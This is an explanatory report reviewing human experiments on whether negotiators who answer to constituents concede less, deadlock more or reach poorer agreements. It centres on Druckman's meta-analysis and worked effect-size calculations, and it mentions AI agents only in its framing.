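# Accountability to constituents and toughness in negotiation: the human experiments and what they predict for AI agents

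## What does it mean for a negotiator to answer to someone else?

People often bargain on behalf of others, as when a union official settles wages for several thousand members or a lawyer settles a claim for a client. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have run experiments testing whether having to answer to those others changes how a person bargains. Most of the early ones found that negotiators who must answer to somebody yield less. The same question now arises for AI agents that negotiate for a person or a company.

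A *representative* is a person who negotiates for one or more other people, called *constituents*. In many experiments, the only constituent is a fellow student. *Principal* is a broader term for the person or organisation that an agent, human or AI, acts for.

*Accountability* means having to justify one's conduct to others who evaluate it and may reward or punish it. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) takes its three parts, justification, evaluation and the constituents' control over rewards, from earlier negotiation experiments. A union official, for example, has to explain the deal to a meeting of members, who judge it and can vote the official out at the next election. Rewards may be formal, such as pay or promotion, or just recognition and standing in the group.

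People can control someone's rewards without asking him to explain what he did. Diners, for example, decide a waiter's tip but rarely ask him to explain his service. In *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) call a person accountable only if he expects an audience to evaluate what he does, believes he may have to explain it, and believes that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation. He only has to expect the evaluation; it need never take place. They also separate accountability from responsibility, which needs no outside audience. A negotiator who would feel bad about a poor deal that nobody else will ever see is responsible for it without being accountable.

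### Between two sets of demands

The standard account of the representative's position comes from labour relations. In the early 1960s Robert McKersie wanted to watch the United Auto Workers, then in talks with the International Harvester Company, decide among themselves when to push and when to concede. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where McKersie later taught, his contact refused to let him into the meetings but agreed to debrief him after each one. McKersie held similar interviews with a company negotiator. These conversations led to one of the main ideas of *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), which he wrote with Richard Walton: a negotiator bargains with his own side as well as with the opponent.

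Walton and McKersie called this "intraorganizational bargaining" and listed it alongside distributive bargaining, integrative bargaining, and managing the relationship between the parties. They wrote that organisations "usually lack internal consensus about the objectives they will attempt to obtain" (quoted in Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015, *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*). Members may disagree about which demands come first, the least they would accept, and how friendly to be with the employer. So the union's negotiator may arrive with a set of partly incompatible wishes instead of clear instructions.

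A negotiator who answers to someone else occupies what Walton and McKersie called a boundary role. Druckman explains in *Boundary Roles* that one force pulls the negotiator towards what the opponent expects and another pulls him towards his own party. He therefore has to watch the other side for signs of movement and his own side for signs of what it wants. Much of bargaining theory deals only with watching the other side. In the "negotiator as bargainer" model, which Druckman contrasts with a "negotiator as representative" model in *Boundary role conflict*, the two people at the table respond to each other's moves.

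In 1976, J. Stacy Adams extended the idea from labour talks to anyone who works at the edge of an organisation, such as a sales agent or a recruiter, and added the problem of distrust. People in these jobs spend their time away from their colleagues and have to be sensitive to what outsiders want and believe. According to McDaniel's summary of Adams's argument in *Boundary Spanners As Organizational Communicators*, this distance can make the organisation suspicious of its agent and eager to monitor him closely. Head office may doubt a sales agent's loyalty, for example, even when he is right that a customer cannot pay more. Outsiders also doubt the agent's credibility.

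Adams's model led to about two decades of experiments, most of them on how representatives respond to pressure from constituents. The experiments were needed because the model describes two opposing pulls but does not specify which is stronger.

### Representing, answering and being watched

To measure how constituents influence negotiators, an experimenter has to compare negotiators who feel that influence with negotiators who do not. Researchers have made this comparison in at least three ways and have not always used distinct names for them.

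Experiments can study accountability in three ways. The first is to compare people who bargain for others with people who bargain for themselves. This changes several things at once, because a representative may feel loyal to the constituents, may be freer or more careful with other people's money, and usually has to face the constituents afterwards. The second is to make everyone a representative and vary only whether they must answer for the result. The third is to vary *surveillance*, meaning whether constituents observe the negotiation itself. A representative can be accountable without surveillance, like a diplomat who negotiates behind closed doors and reports home the next day.

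Gelfand and Realo's laboratory experiment is a fairly clean case of varying accountability alone. Every participant represented a teammate who was absent from the negotiation. Half expected to justify the agreement afterwards, and half expected it to stay confidential. The experiment switched all three parts of accountability on or off together, so it cannot show which part is responsible for any effect. In a companion study, students imagined a negotiation rather than taking part in one, and only those given the low-accountability version read that they had "complete authority" over the decision. That comparison is less clean because either having full authority or not having to explain oneself might make a person more willing to concede.

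In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, Mosterd and Rutte (2000) describe their experiment as one about accountability, but they compare people negotiating only for themselves with people negotiating on behalf of constituents. A difference between the two could come from accountability or simply from having a group to bargain for.

*Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993), the main statistical summary of the early experiments, contains the same mixture. Its "representation" category compares negotiators who represent a group and are accountable to it with negotiators who represent only themselves. In some of these studies, teammates sat in the room during the bargaining. In another, from 1967, the teammates were absent and the representatives had no superiors to answer to. A separate category, "visibility", compares observed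 talks with private ones. The observers may be teammates or other onlookers, so this category is broader than surveillance by constituents.

Surveillance seems to have an effect separate from that of accountability. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, describes research by Peter Carnevale in which being observed made negotiators less cooperative even when their constituents did not hold them accountable for the settlement. An experiment that adds an audience and a duty to report at the same time therefore can't show which of them caused a change in behavior.

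### When refusing to concede pays

Whether toughness serves the constituents depends on what the two sides are bargaining over. In *distributive bargaining*, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Integrative bargaining* involves several issues, and trades between them can make both sides better off. A *concession* is a move towards the other side's position, and an *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without agreement. The *joint outcome* is the sum of what both sides gain.

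Suppose a farm supplies vegetables to a restaurant, and the two must settle how soon the restaurant pays and how early in the morning the farm delivers. The farm wants quick payment and late delivery, and the restaurant wants the opposite. On each issue, a side earns all the points the issue is worth to it if it gets its own terms, half if the two meet halfway, and none if it gives way. If they reach no agreement, both sides earn nothing.

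Suppose first that each issue is worth 50 points to each side. Then suppose instead that payment is worth 80 points to the farm and 20 to the restaurant, while delivery is worth 20 to the farm and 80 to the restaurant.

| Result (farm + restaurant = joint outcome) | Both value the issues equally | They value the issues differently |
|---|---|---|
| They split both issues halfway | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
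| They trade: quick payment for early delivery | 50 + 50 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| The restaurant gives way on both | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Impasse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With equal values, the bargaining is distributive. Every agreement in the table adds up to 100, so one side can get more than 50 only if the other accepts less. Refusing to concede is a gamble, but it can be sensible. If *p* is the chance that the restaurant concedes everything, a farm that holds out for everything earns 100 × *p* on average, which is more than the 50 it could get by splitting whenever *p* is above one half.

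With unequal values, splitting both issues still gives the farm 40 + 10 = 50 and the restaurant 10 + 40 = 50, but the farm can now earn 80 by trading. Holding out for everything therefore does better on average only if the restaurant gives way more than 80 per cent of the time. When the restaurant does give way, the farm gains 20 points over trading, but the restaurant loses 80, and the joint outcome falls from 160 to 100. If both sides hold out, they lose all 160 points.

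Integrative bargaining rewards negotiators for conceding on the issues that matter less to them, rather than for being soft on everything. A pair that splits both issues halfway has conceded on both and still wasted 60 points. In the best agreement, the farm holds firm on payment and gives way on delivery, where it loses 20 points and the restaurant gains 80. A representative who is afraid to be seen conceding anything will refuse even this small concession, and may never find out that it was small.

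Most real negotiations mix the two kinds. Lipsky and colleagues point out that Walton and McKersie meant them as ends of a spectrum, though later users often treated them as a choice between competing and cooperating.

### How a typical experiment runs

Most of the experiments give students a simplified version of a real bargaining problem. In the usual session, as Druckman describes it, they receive a background briefing, prepare, negotiate, and then answer questions about how it went, all within about two hours.

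Gelfand and Realo ran their version with 102 students at a university in the American Midwest. They put the students into teams of two and gave each team ten minutes to get acquainted. Then they separated the teammates and told each student to represent their teammate, the "manager", in a negotiation over an advertisement. Some teams were buying the advertisement for a gallery and others were selling it for a printing company. The students did not know that everyone had been made a representative and that no manager was waiting for the result.

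The parties negotiated the discount, the number of colours, the payment time, and the advertisement's circulation. Each issue had five possible settlements, and each student had a private chart listing how many points each settlement was worth to them. Discount and colours were distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. Payment time mattered more to one side and circulation more to the other, so a pair that fully traded one for the other could earn 6,200 points each on these two issues. The negotiators could talk about their points but could not show each other their charts. More points meant more lottery tickets for cash prizes.

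The experiment varied accountability through a paragraph in the instructions. Students in the high-accountability condition read that they would have to write a one-page essay justifying the agreement, and that the manager would read it, evaluate them, and then decide how many of the tickets they received. The others read that the agreement would be "totally confidential", that the manager would neither see it nor evaluate them, and that the two teammates would share the tickets equally. All the students then answered questions about how much scrutiny they expected, to check that they had absorbed the instructions. The pairs negotiated face to face for up to 15 minutes.

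Researchers then have several things they can measure:

- **Concessions:** how far a negotiator moves from the opening position. A farm that opens by demanding 100 points and settles for 80 has conceded 20.
- **Time to agreement:** the minutes or the number of offers that a pair needs.
- **Impasse:** whether the pair fails to agree before the time runs out.
- **Own outcome and joint outcome:** the points that one negotiator earns, and the points that both earn together.

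These measures can diverge. A representative who concedes little may earn more than the opponent, or may reach an impasse and earn nothing. A pair that reaches an impasse also has no time to agreement to record. Druckman mentions an experiment with a 12-round limit in which such pairs were given an arbitrary score of 13, a choice that may have understated the effect being studied.

Studies also differ in how they measure concessions. Some record the actual offers. Gelfand and Realo asked the students before the negotiation how willing they were to concede, and afterwards how much they thought they had conceded. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because people who expect to justify themselves may also describe their own conduct differently.

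Gelfand and Realo always paired accountable representatives with each other and unaccountable ones with each other, then averaged the scores within each of the 51 pairs. The average pair scored about 5,814 points per person, out of 6,200 available. Because this average is half the pair's joint outcome, it can show whether accountability makes a pair waste value, but not whether a tough representative takes points from a softer opponent. Testing that requires pairing an accountable negotiator with one who answers to nobody.

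## Do accountable representatives concede less and deadlock more?

Representatives who must answer to constituents usually concede less than other negotiators. It is much less certain that they also deadlock more often, because few experiments measured this and the results conflict. Fewer concessions do not necessarily mean longer talks, more deadlocks or poorer agreements, so each of these outcomes needs separate evidence.

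### Loyalty to the group's position

The psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton did much of the earliest work. *From Industrial Warfare to Collaboration*, a lecture by Blake (1961), covers the 30 experiments they had run by then, with about 1,000 adults from industrial organisations in more than 150 groups. Each experiment lasted about two weeks. The members of each group first worked together for ten hours or more. The experimenters then set two matched groups against each other, and each group wrote its own solution to a problem that everyone knew well. After the groups had studied both solutions and questioned each other about them, their representatives met to decide which was better.

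Blake reported that the "most likely result" of these meetings was deadlock. Representatives rarely voted against their own group's solution, even when they felt obliged to judge objectively. He attributed this to how their groups would receive them. A representative who won would return a hero and one who accepted the rival solution would look like a traitor, while one who deadlocked would be seen as neither. An impartial judge then chose the winner, usually without much hesitation.

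The contrast between the judge and the representatives is weak evidence that loyalty swayed the representatives' votes. The judge had not helped to write either solution and had not spent days with the people who did. Blake's tests also showed that members knew their own group's solution better than the rival one and often failed to notice points the two had in common. So a representative who voted for his own side may simply have believed its solution was better.

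The design also ruled out partial concessions. A union official who wants a 5 per cent raise can accept 3 per cent, but these representatives could only win, lose or deadlock. Blake and Mouton chose this deliberately. *Reactions to Intergroup Competition Under Win-Lose Conditions* (Blake and Mouton, 1961) goes on to apply what they had learned from such contests to a real conflict between a management and a union. In his lecture, Blake agreed "in a sense" with people who thought a design with room for compromise would be closer to real labour relations. But he wanted to see hostility in the open, and he suspected that many peaceful-looking relationships between unions and managers were uneasy truces. That is a fair reason to study all-or-nothing contests, but the frequent deadlocks are weak evidence about bargaining over something that can be divided, such as money.

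### Druckman's objection

Almost thirty years later, in 1989, Blake and Mouton still held that belonging to a group has "a vast influence" on behaviour, and they put the competitiveness of representatives down to loyalty. Druckman objected that several other things in their experiments could have produced the same behaviour:

- **Preparation.** Negotiators who plan a strategy with their own group tend to be less flexible than negotiators who only study the issues.
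- **The structure of the problem.** An all-or-nothing choice leaves no room for compromise.
- **Attitude.** Some negotiators arrive expecting a contest.
- **Messages from constituents.** What the group tells its representative during the talks can itself make him more or less competitive.

Druckman pointed out that each of these had affected bargaining in other experiments. When negotiators both prepare a position and represent a group, for example, it is hard to tell which makes them tougher. Suppose a team drafts a position and one member then goes to defend it. If he refuses to concede, he may be afraid of disappointing the team or attached to a position he helped write. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary preparation and representation separately, so that some people prepare a position without representing anybody.

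In the 1960s, Druckman simulated collective bargaining for *Dogmatism, prenegotiation experience, and simulated group representation as determinants of dyadic behavior*. He varied how the negotiators prepared, whether they represented a group or only themselves, and how dogmatic they were. He ran each of the eight combinations 15 times, for 120 negotiations in all. He chose people with extreme scores on a scale of attitudes to labour and management, and gave them the union or the company side according to their views.

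Representing a group made almost no difference to how much these negotiators conceded. With 120 negotiations, the study would probably have detected a large effect. But Druckman's representatives had no superiors to answer to, and their teammates were not in the room. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that representing a group in name is enough to make people tough, but it doesn't show what happens when the group can hold its representative accountable.

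Preparation also had little effect in this experiment. Druckman later blamed his own instructions, which were vague about how to prepare a strategy. In a study published in 1968, he told some people precisely how to prepare formal positions, and they yielded much less than people who had only studied the issues. So at least one of the factors mixed into Blake and Mouton's design can produce stubbornness by itself.

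### Fewer concessions

The evidence on concessions is the strongest of the four kinds. In eleven of the twelve comparisons in Druckman's review, representatives yielded less than other negotiators. The exception is an experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, in which the negotiators had a cooperative outlook. Eight of the eleven differences are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

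Several of these experiments made different comparisons. Richard Klimoski (1972) compared negotiators whose constituents would evaluate their performance with negotiators who faced no such evaluation. Alan Benton (1972) compared representatives who were accountable to their constituents with those who were not. Neil Vidmar (1971) compared negotiating groups made up of representatives with discussion groups whose members represented nobody. Hermann and Kogan (1967), in *Negotiation in Leader and Delegate Groups*, compared delegates with group leaders.

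The table gives Druckman's figures for these four experiments and for his own from 1967. The *effect size r* is a correlation between condition and behaviour and ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that representatives, or the more accountable negotiators, yielded less.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect size r | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druckman | Negotiating for a simulated organisation or for oneself | 0.05 | No |
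| Klimoski | Evaluated by constituents or not | 0.16 | Yes |
| Benton | Accountable or unaccountable representatives | 0.26 | No |
| Vidmar | Negotiating as representatives or discussing | 0.29 | Yes |
| Hermann and Kogan | Delegates or leaders | 0.39 | No |

A larger r can still fail the significance test if the experiment is small. Hermann and Kogan, for example, had only 20 groups, while Klimoski's much smaller effect comes from nearly ten times as many scores.

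Klimoski's and Benton's experiments come closest to testing accountability itself, since they varied whether constituents would judge the negotiator. According to a later summary in *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel, van Deemen and colleagues, 2017), Klimoski's negotiators made fewer concessions and used more contentious tactics when they were accountable. Benton's result points the same way, but chance alone would produce a difference of that size almost one time in ten. One clear result and one suggestive one are decent support for an effect of accountability, though much less than the full count of eleven might imply.

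The count also mixes different measures. Druckman counted as "yielding" people's moves during the talks, their perceptions, their stated intentions and the final outcomes. Vidmar's experiment was about what its title calls "negotiation effectiveness", so its findings may concern the quality of the result as much as the size of the concessions.

*Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) later found the same tendency in people who negotiated alone. They became more competitive when they were made accountable to constituents. Members of negotiating teams shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the outcome.

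### Splitting the difference

Hermann and Kogan's experiment is harder to interpret than its r of 0.39 suggests. They compared ten groups of leaders with ten groups of delegates, matched so that they started from similar positions. The delegates more often reached agreement through compromise, tending to settle near the average of their opening positions, while the leaders more often adopted one side's position outright.

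Suppose the two sides have to agree on the lowest odds of success at which someone should take a risk. One side says 3 in 10 and the other says 7 in 10. If two delegates settle on 5 in 10, each has moved two points. If two leaders settle on 3 in 10, one has moved four points and the other hasn't moved. The total movement is the same, so whether the delegates yielded less depends on what yielding means. They were less willing to abandon their position, which may be why Druckman counted them as the tougher negotiators, but they were more willing to meet halfway.

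Meeting halfway appeals to delegates who have to report back, because neither goes home having given up everything. Druckman similarly wrote that the option of splitting gave delegates a way to agree without compromising "too much". Accountability may therefore make people avoid one-sided concessions in particular, while leaving them quite willing to make moderate ones that the other side matches.

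Kogan and Lamm (1969), in *Risk Taking in the Context of Intergroup Negotiation*, found the same habit among elected representatives. They put men into groups of three, and each group agreed on answers to half of a twelve-item questionnaire. For each item, the men read about a person choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one, and decided what odds of success would justify the risk. Each group then elected one member to defend its interests, picked another as an alternate, and left the third without a role. Next, each man had to agree on all twelve items with his counterpart from another group.

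The elected representatives reached agreement by averaging. The alternates and the men without a role moved towards riskier answers than they had started with, as people often do when they discuss such questions freely. The same difference appeared on the six items that the groups had never discussed. The representatives had no group position to defend on those items, so the role itself seems to have made them more guarded. But averaging involves concessions, so the experiment fits poorly with any simple claim that representatives refuse to concede.

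The leaders in Hermann and Kogan's study are also an awkward comparison group, because they represented groups of their own and differed from delegates mainly in having more authority and flexibility. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving negotiators less freedom to decide, which is related to accountability but not the same.

### Longer talks

Representatives also tend to take longer to agree, though the results vary widely. Druckman analysed time separately, and included only measures that at least four studies had used. The largest delay came from an experiment by Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister (1972), in which children divided resources either for a team or for themselves. Representing a team had a correlation of 0.56 with taking longer. The children's teammates were present during the bargaining, so being watched may have caused some of the delay.

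Hermann and Kogan expected delegates to take longer than leaders because delegates had less authority to decide. They found no such difference, and Druckman puts the correlation at −0.10, which would mean the delegates were very slightly faster. But some delegate groups settled quickly and others took a long time, while the leaders fell in between. The slower delegates were less satisfied with their leaders, less committed to what their own side had decided, and less satisfied with the final agreement.

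Druckman suggests that a delegate's poor relationship with his leader may prolong a negotiation even when the eventual compromise is the same. This is plausible, but the causation could be reversed, since a long and frustrating argument might make a delegate unhappy with his leader and the deal.

### More impasses?

Blake's frequent deadlocks came from contests in which compromise was impossible, and he did not compare his representatives with ordinary negotiators. Four other experiments did compare how often negotiations deadlocked. One found more deadlocks among representatives, one found no difference, one found that the difference depended on time pressure, and one found a small increase that could be due to chance.

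The clearest increase in deadlock comes from Kogan, Lamm and Trommsdorff (1969), *Negotiation by Leaders in the Presence of Their Delegates*. They split each group of eight people into four pairs and randomly made one member of each pair the leader and the other the delegate. Each pair first agreed on answers to half of the risk questionnaire. Then either the four leaders or the four delegates tried to reach consensus on every item while their partners watched. The delegates consulted their partners more than the leaders did and failed to reach consensus more often.

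The partners watched in both conditions, so observation alone cannot explain the difference. The conditions differed in who watched whom. Delegates negotiated in front of their leaders, and Kogan and colleagues thought this made delegates afraid of being punished for straying from the agreed position. Leaders who negotiated in front of their delegates seemed to worry more about losing face. Hermann and Kogan had also predicted more deadlocks among delegates than among leaders, but did not find them. Because their experiment was small and deadlock is an all-or-nothing outcome, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

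Mosterd and Rutte found that the effect of accountability on impasse depends on time pressure. They used a bargaining game with the payoffs of "chicken", in which a negotiator gains by holding out if the other side gives way, but an impasse is the worst result for everyone.

Time pressure made people who negotiated only for themselves less competitive, and more of their negotiations ended in agreement. It had the opposite effect on people who negotiated on behalf of constituents, who became more competitive and reached an impasse more often.

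The result for people bargaining for themselves fits the studies Druckman reviewed, in which time pressure generally made people yield more and, in every study that measured speed, led to faster agreements. The result for representatives runs against that pattern and undermines the common assumption that a deadline will force stubborn negotiators to settle. But the reversal may come partly from having a group to defend rather than from having to answer to it.

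Research on hired agents offers a little indirect support. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* found that property sales ended in impasse more often when an agent was involved. But an agent changes much more than accountability, including how many people must be satisfied before a deal can go through.

The most recent of the four experiments looked at bargaining among three people. Bouwman and colleagues recruited 87 students from a public administration course at a Dutch university and had them negotiate in groups of three, with five minutes for each round. The players, A, B and C, had to form a coalition and divide its points:

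| Coalition | Points to divide |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 70 |
| A, B and C together (the "grand coalition") | 80 |
| No coalition | 0 |

The grand coalition is worth the most, at 80 points, but two players can often do better by leaving out the third. If A and B split their 60 points evenly, they get 30 each, compared with under 27 each from an even three-way split. However the 80 points are divided, some pair could do better alone, because preventing that would take at least 85 points.

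In the accountable condition, each player had a personal "viewer", another student who watched the negotiation and earned a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the player's points. After two minutes the players stopped to report to their viewers and hear their reactions. They then negotiated for three more minutes, and at the end each viewer gave a green or a red card. Players who received a red card lost two points. Players in the other condition negotiated without viewers.

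The accountable players failed to reach an agreement in 4 of their 60 rounds, while the players without viewers agreed in all 54 of theirs. Bouwman and colleagues report this as support for their prediction that accountability leads to more failed negotiations, but their significance test covers the whole pattern of coalitions, most of which has nothing to do with impasse. If four failures were scattered at random over the 114 rounds, all four would fall in the accountable condition about 7 per cent of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because the same students played several rounds. Bouwman and colleagues also note that the short time limit may have contributed to the failures.

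### Poorer and more lopsided agreements

The same experiment provides much better evidence that accountability can worsen the agreements people do reach. The players formed the grand coalition of all three in 48 of 54 rounds (89 per cent) without viewers, but in 22 of 60 (37 per cent) with them. In more than half of the rounds with viewers, two players made a deal and left the third with nothing.

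Over six rounds, in which a group could earn at most 480 points, the groups without viewers earned about 464 on average and the accountable groups about 375, a statistically significant difference. The accountable groups would have earned 1,050 more points in total if they had formed the grand coalition every time. They lost 320 of those points to impasses and 730 to agreements that left somebody out.

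The viewers seem to have encouraged players to attend to their own scores at the group's expense. That does not necessarily make the players tough in the sense of refusing to concede, since a player can leave the third person out and still be generous to his partner. It is also impossible to tell which part of the viewers' role mattered, because they watched, gave advice, had a stake in the player's points, and could impose a penalty.

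The penalties seem to have had little effect. Players with lower scores received more red cards over the whole experiment, so the viewers did punish poor results. But a red card in one round did not predict a player's score in the next. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that sanctions have little impact when negotiations are repeated. Their experiment was a mild test of that idea, because a red card deducted only two points and players never faced the same viewer twice. They had no need to win back a viewer they had disappointed, whereas a union official faces the same members year after year. The experiment also doesn't show whether players behaved differently from the start because they knew that a red card was possible.

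Other experiments give less reason to expect lopsided agreements. Hermann and Kogan's delegates reached more even settlements than the leaders did, because they split the difference. In *The influence of conflict of interest*, a dissertation on negotiators in a simulated prison committee, the effect of accountability depended on how much the two sides' interests clashed.

In *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, 96 men negotiated in pairs over how to divide $40,000 among four programmes for prisoners, with each man representing one of two factions. A sharper clash of interests made a balanced compromise harder to reach when the men were highly accountable to their factions, but not when they were less accountable.

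## How large is the effect?

Representatives yield modestly less than other negotiators. The best estimate is an average correlation of 0.24, from Druckman's meta-analysis of more than 70 bargaining experiments published between 1966 and 1991. A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them. Druckman examined eight influences on how far negotiators yield, so we can also compare the effect of representing a group with that of, say, a deadline.

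The averages below come from his 1993 working paper. In the revised version, published in 1994, he sorted some of the experiments differently.

### From a test result to a correlation

Bargaining experiments measure yielding in points, offers or steps on a scale, so averaging their raw results would make no sense. Most of them do report an F ratio, however. F compares the variation between two conditions with the variation among people within each condition. It grows when the conditions differ more, but also when the experiment has more participants. Druckman removed the influence of sample size with this formula:

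r = √(F / (F + df))

Here df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of separate scores minus the number of groups. In one of the experiments in which children divided resources for a team or for themselves, F was 4.86 with 20 degrees of freedom:

r = √(4.86 / 24.86) = √0.195 = 0.44

The formula always gives a positive number, so Druckman added a minus sign when representatives yielded more than the others. If an experiment had several measures of yielding, he first averaged their effects. For example, Gruder (1971) compared accountable with unaccountable bargainers and found effects of 0.24 on one measure and 0.34 on another, which count as a single effect of 0.29.

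Druckman found an unweighted average r of 0.24 across the twelve experiments on representation. Without Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment, which had an r of −0.46, the average rises to 0.30. Representatives also took longer to agree, with an average r of 0.26, or 0.31 without Hermann and Kogan's slightly negative result.

### What a correlation of 0.24 looks like

A correlation is hard to picture, but it converts into a standardised difference, *d*, which expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size:

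d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.48 / 0.97 ≈ 0.49

The average representative concedes about half a standard deviation less than the average person who bargains for themselves. If people who bargain for themselves concede 40 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, representatives would concede about 30.

The two groups would still overlap a lot. If concessions follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 69 per cent of representatives concede less than the average person bargaining alone. If one person is picked at random from each group, the representative will be tougher about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Using 0.30 instead of 0.24 raises the 64 to 67.

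Effects of this size are common in behavioural research. Druckman cites other meta-analyses with averages of 0.26 for flight simulator training and 0.41 for the effect of different goal structures on achievement in learning groups.

### Representation compared with other influences

The table shows seven of the eight influences. The last column uses the same conversion as above and gives the number of random pairs, out of 100, in which the person in the condition described would yield less than the person in the opposite condition.

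| Influence | Negotiators yield less when they | Average r | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | prepare a strategy instead of studying the issues | 0.39 | 73 |
| Orientation | see the negotiation as a contest | 0.39 | 73 |
| Time pressure | have no deadline and pay nothing for delay | 0.37 | 71 |
| Opponent's strategy | face a tough opponent | 0.33 | 69 |
| Visibility | have an audience | 0.28 | 66 |
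| Representation | represent a group | 0.24 | 64 |
| Size of the issue | bargain over something important | 0.13 | 57 |

Druckman states five of these averages. The averages for time pressure and the opponent's strategy were calculated for this report from the individual effects he lists. The eighth influence, how far apart the two sides start, is among the stronger ones.

Blake and Mouton treated loyalty to the group as the main reason representatives compete. Druckman reasoned that if they were right, representation should have the largest average effect. It ranked seventh out of eight, or sixth without the negative experiment. This is strong evidence that loyalty alone doesn't explain why representatives are stubborn.

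Druckman's results are weaker evidence that groups matter little. Negotiators who prepared a strategy usually did so with members of their own group. The strongest orientation effect, 0.66, comes from an experiment by Organ in which teammates urged the representative to be competitive or cooperative just before the talks. So some of what Druckman counts under preparation and orientation is influence from the group. Simply being a representative seems to matter less.

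The size of an effect also depends on how strongly the experimenter applies the cause. Blake and Mouton's groups worked together for several times as long as a session lasted in most of the experiments Druckman reviewed. A student who met his teammate half an hour ago feels little loyalty to him. The ranking therefore applies to these influences at the strengths a laboratory session can produce.

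### Separating accountability from representation

In the 1994 version, Druckman took accountability out of the mixed category of representation and made it a ninth variable. Accountability, representation and the opponent's strategy were in the middle of the ranking, with significantly weaker effects than orientation, preparation, time pressure and the initial distance between the sides.

Visibility had ranked slightly above representation a year earlier, but it fell to the bottom of the new ranking, next to the size of the issue. Small differences in rank evidently depend on how one sorts the experiments. Druckman had warned in 1993 that each category had too few studies for significance tests to distinguish the averages.

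The 1994 version also reports that strong pressure to be accountable did not make the effects larger. This is surprising because Druckman had suggested the opposite in 1993, after comparing the strongest and weakest experiments. He thought then that representatives would be especially unwilling to compromise when they answered to superiors who gave them little latitude and held them closely to account.

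The 1993 figures give no reason to think that having to answer to a group has a larger effect than representing one. Klimoski's, Benton's and Gruder's experiments, and one by Benton and Druckman (1973), compared accountable negotiators with unaccountable ones. Their four effects average 0.26. The other seven positive results average 0.34, and most of them compared representatives with people who represented nobody. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt called their paper *Accountability to Constituents*, so their negative result arguably belongs with the first four, and including it lowers that average to 0.11. These averages are new calculations from very few experiments, so the comparison is rough.

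### How reliable is the average?

Druckman's average gives every experiment the same weight, whereas most meta-analyses give more weight to larger and more precise studies (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Conducting a Meta-Analysis*). The table lists the eleven positive results from largest experiment to smallest. Two of them, Zechmeister and Druckman (1973) and Rozelle and Druckman (1971), compared a team's representatives with people acting for themselves.

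| Experiment | Degrees of freedom | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|
| Klimoski | 184 | 0.16 |
| Druckman (1967) | 112 | 0.05 |
| Gruder | 88 | 0.29 |
| Zechmeister and Druckman | 80 | 0.35 |
| Vidmar | 80 | 0.29 |
| Rozelle and Druckman | 48 | 0.33 |
| Benton and Druckman | 44 | 0.32 |
| Benton | 40 | 0.26 |
| Children dividing resources, one comparison | 20 | 0.44 |
| Hermann and Kogan | 18 | 0.39 |
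| Children dividing resources, another comparison | 15 | 0.53 |

Weighting these results by their degrees of freedom lowers their average from about 0.30 to 0.24. Druckman did not make this calculation, which still leaves out the negative experiment. Including that experiment would lower the average to 0.20 if it had 40 degrees of freedom, or to 0.17 if it had 80. An estimate of about 0.2 therefore seems fairer than 0.24. Degrees of freedom are an imperfect weight, though, because two people in the same negotiation influence each other, and an experiment that scores them separately contains less information than its degrees of freedom suggest.

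The smaller experiments also found larger effects. The average r is 0.45 in the three smallest and 0.17 in the three largest. Publication bias could produce this pattern. With 20 degrees of freedom, an experiment needs an r of at least 0.42 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but with 184 it needs only 0.14. If journals prefer significant results, the small experiments they print will mostly be those that happened to find a large effect. But the effect in those two comparisons may really have been larger because the children's teammates were present.

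Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis had appeared in refereed journals, so it could easily have missed unpublished studies that found no effect. Druckman's only check for this was the "fail-safe N", the number of extra studies with null results it would take to make a category's combined result non-significant, in his case at the 1 per cent level. He reports a figure above 50 for preparation, orientation and the initial distance between the sides, but not for representation.

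Fail-safe N is in any case a test of whether an effect exists, which is a much easier question than how large it is. Druckman converted each experiment's result to a standard score, z, and combined the N scores in a category like this:

Z = (sum of the z scores) / √N

Suppose another twelve experiments on representation went unpublished, and their effects averaged zero. Including them would leave the sum unchanged and double N, so Z would shrink only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and could easily remain significant. The average effect, however, would halve to 0.12.

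Averaging also hides variation within and between experiments. In Hamner's experiment on time pressure, the effect was 0.04 on one measure of yielding and 0.50 on another, and the analysis used the average, 0.27. Across the twelve experiments on representation, effects ranged from −0.46 to 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, as large as the average effect. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular negotiation.

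Researchers had developed and tested their ideas about accountability mostly on students and mostly on Western samples. Gelfand and Realo point out that Western populations make up roughly 27 per cent of humankind.

Druckman was an author of six of the twelve experiments on representation. Those six have an average effect of 0.33, against 0.15 for the six by other people, so if anything his experiments made representation look more important than it otherwise would have. One might worry about the opposite bias, because his dissertation had found the role of representative less important than the situation and the negotiator's attitudes. In *Justice, Turning Points, and Bridging Research and Practice*, a 2016 interview with Polly Walker, he said that the meta-analysis "more or less" confirmed that finding.

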